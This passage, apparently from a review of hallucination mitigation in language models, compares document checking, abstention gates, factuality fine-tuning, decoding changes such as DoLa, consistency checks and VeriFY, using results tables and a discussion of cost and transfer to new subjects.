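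Checking a model's output against documents can expose an error that the model always repeats, provided the documents are right. The RARR paper points out that a source can support a claim and still be wrong. For example, Google Scholar now lists some works that exist only as citations in other papers, so a checker that relied on those listings could accept an invented reference as real.

Documents may also contradict each other. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a system that combines an instruction to abstain with an automatic gate. The gate uses the agreement among three answers ($A$), the overlap between responses to a question and to a rephrased version of it ($P$), and the share of the response's words that appear in the supplied text ($C$). It blocks the response if

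$$1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3} > 0.55$$

The main test had only 50 questions. Ten of them came with documents that contradicted each other, so the right response was to abstain. The gate alone let an answer through on 70% of those ten for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because the models picked one document's answer and repeated it consistently. That answer looked well supported because it appeared in the supplied text.

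| Model | No intervention | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

*Share of the 50 questions on which the system answered when it should have abstained, as Hintsanen reports it.*

This test gives little support for Hintsanen's conclusion that the instruction and the gate work best together. For the GPT-4o models, adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing. Both versions declined one of the ten questions that the models could have answered from the documents. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the improvement from 6% to 4% comes from a single question.

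The gate made more difference in a second test, with 100 questions from TruthfulQA and no documents. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction to abstain on only 62 questions, and the gate raised this to 100. But this test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a correct one, so a system that never answered would have scored perfectly. The gate may still be useful for models that don't reliably follow instructions, but all three models are old, and better models may need it less.

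### Training and changes to decoding, compared directly

Results from separate studies can't show whether correcting outputs works better than changing the training data. Chain-of-Verification raised the share of true claims in Llama 65B's biographies by 15.5 percentage points, while *FLAME*'s change to the fine-tuning answers raised the share in a smaller Llama 2 model's biographies by about 5 points. But the models, the people they wrote about and the lengths of the biographies all differed. A fair comparison has to start from the same model and use the same questions.

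*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison, between training and changes to decoding, the process by which a model chooses its next word. Decoding changes act while the model is writing, so they are not strictly output corrections, but they also leave the training data unchanged.

The researchers started with 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, fine-tuned in the ordinary way to write short biographies and answer medical questions. For the training method, they collected several responses to each prompt, estimated how truthful each one was, and trained the model to prefer the more truthful response in each pair. This changes both the training examples and the reward, which now depends on truthfulness.

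One method of estimating truthfulness compared each claim with Wikipedia. Another turned each claim into a question, had Llama 1 answer it 20 times, and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence in the claim. The second method applies a consistency check when the training data is made, so nobody has to run it each time the model responds.

The researchers compared these with two changes to decoding, inference-time intervention and DoLa. Inference-time intervention shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with true claims. DoLa subtracts an earlier layer's scores for each possible next word from the final layer's, which favours words that become more likely between the two layers (*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, 2025).

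| Version of Llama 2 | Biographies: true / false claims | Share true | Medical answers: true / false claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Inference-time intervention | 18.5 / 5.8 | 76.0% | 11.0 / 4.1 | 73.0% |
| DoLa | 13.4 / 5.8 | 69.6% | 9.7 / 4.4 | 69.0% |
| Trained on confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |
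| Trained on Wikipedia checks | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Trained on Wikipedia checks, with DoLa | 16.2 / 2.7 | 86.5% | 12.6 / 3.4 | 79.4% |

*Average number of claims per response.*

Training on checks against Wikipedia gave the highest share of true claims of any single method, in both tasks and for both models. It also increased the number of true claims, so the models didn't become more accurate merely by writing less. Adding DoLa raised the share further in every comparison except Llama 2's biographies.

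Training on the model's own confidence gave less consistent results. It removed most of the false claims from Llama 2's biographies, but Llama 1's medical answers ended up with slightly more false claims than before. Like a consistency check, the method also misses falsehoods that the model always repeats, because they get high confidence scores.

Tian and colleagues trained and tested the best version with similar automatic checks against Wikipedia, which could have inflated its score. But people who checked some of Llama 1's biographies also found that the share of true claims rose from 58% to 85%. The test covered only 59 people and 50 medical conditions, all with Wikipedia pages. The study shows that training can work better than these changes to decoding, but it didn't test semantic entropy, Chain-of-Verification or RARR.

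### Trained abstention against a consistency check

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison in *Do I Really Know?*. They applied three methods to the same small and mid-sized models, including the six in the table below, and tested them on the same trivia questions. The first method fine-tunes the model to abstain on questions it previously answered wrongly, much like R-Tuning. The second is a consistency check, in which the model abstains when its sampled answers disagree. The third, the researchers' own VeriFY, trains the model to check its answers before it gives a final answer.

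| Model | No intervention | Trained to abstain | Consistency check | VeriFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.5 / 40.8 | 46.6 / 13.2 | 50.0 / 16.4 | 54.4 / 17.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 64.3 / 6.9 | 74.0 / 11.3 | 74.3 / 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 / 40.5 | 33.5 / 5.7 | 14.8 / 1.7 | 50.0 / 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 / 32.2 | 52.9 / 7.9 | 54.9 / 6.9 | 60.9 / 9.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.5 / 21.4 | 54.3 / 11.4 | 32.1 / 1.7 | 62.3 / 12.4 |
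| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 70.2 / 9.5 | 58.4 / 2.1 | 75.0 / 10.1 |

*Percentage of TriviaQA questions answered right / wrong.*

Neither trained abstention nor the consistency check was better for every model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the consistency check gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. For Gemma-2-9B, it kept nearly 10 percentage points more right answers but let through about 4 points more wrong ones. For the Llama models and Qwen2.5-3B, the check was more cautious. It removed nearly all the errors, but it also removed almost three-quarters of Qwen2.5-3B's right answers.

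Which method scores better therefore depends largely on how harmful an error is. If a wrong answer loses one point, the consistency check has the higher net score for three of these six models and trained abstention for the other three. For Llama-3.1-8B, trained abstention scores higher at that penalty, but the check scores higher if the penalty exceeds about 1.6 points. A different threshold for disagreement would also change the results, so these figures compare particular settings of each method.

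VeriFY combines the two approaches. To build its training examples, the researchers had a model answer a question and a stronger model write a different question to test that answer. The first model answered the test question without seeing its original answer, then tried the original question again. A judge decided whether its two answers to the original question were consistent. If they were, the example ends with the answer; otherwise, it ends with an abstention.

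These examples contain false statements, because a model has to see itself make mistakes in order to learn to catch them. In the version shown in the table, the researchers left false answers out of the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j:\,H_j = 0}\;\sum_{t} \log p(t \mid \text{everything before } t)$$

Here $H_j$ is 1 if stage $j$ of the example contains a false answer and 0 otherwise, and $t$ runs over the tokens in that stage. The false answer stays in the model's input, but the training doesn't reward reproducing it. The researchers also discarded examples in which the model had consistently repeated a wrong answer, since these would have taught it to treat a false answer as reliable.

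VeriFY kept more right answers than either of the other methods for all six models in the table. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it had the best net score for five models and came within 0.2 points of the untreated model for Llama-3.1-8B. With a three-point penalty, VeriFY was best only for Gemma-2-9B, the consistency check was best for Qwen2.5-7B and both Llama models, and trained abstention was best for the other two.

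VeriFY's gains could come from better judgement about when to abstain, or partly from the extra text the model writes while checking itself. The comparison covers only short trivia questions and models with up to 12 billion parameters. It tests neither cleaner pretraining text nor document checks such as RARR. There are still too few direct tests of training against output correction to support a general ranking.

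### Cost, new subjects and closed models

The practical differences between the approaches are clearer than the differences in accuracy. A developer pays for training once per model, whereas an output check adds to the cost of every response. Kalai and colleagues spent about $2,779 on their experiment with the four frontier models, or roughly 3 cents for each question under each scoring instruction. Suppose a check adds 2 cents to each response, and a training run that avoids the same errors costs $20,000. The check would cost less in total until the model had produced a million responses.

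Training also needs labelled or checked examples, and those suited to one model may not suit the next. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier study that paid about $2,000 for people to check 505 biographies. They produced their own training data much more cheaply by using automatic checks. Chain-of-Verification requires the model to write and answer several extra questions per response, although it can answer them at the same time. VeriFY needs a training run and also makes each response longer.

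Consistency checks transfer easily to new subjects because they don't depend on examples of errors. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy, which needs no training, with a classifier trained on a model's internal activity. The classifier did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets. So did the probes that Tan and colleagues tested for finding self-consistent errors. Training a model to abstain also carried over only partly to a new set of questions in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Altinisik and colleagues, however, report that VeriFY works on other datasets after training on one.

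Document checks need no examples of a new subject either, but they need reliable documents about it. So they suit a question about a well-known disease but not one about a private person's birthday or a company's unpublished records. In those cases, a consistency check can still detect that a model is guessing, though it can't find the right answer.

Someone who can use a model only through a company's website can still ask it the same question twice or check its response against documents. They can't fine-tune it on chosen examples unless the company allows this, and they can't apply DoLa or inference-time intervention, which need access to the model's internal activity. They can, however, run the response through a second model whose internal activity they can access, and look for errors with a probe trained on answers already marked right or wrong. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests,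 a probe of Llama-3.1-70B detected Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors better than a probe of Qwen itself, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.83.
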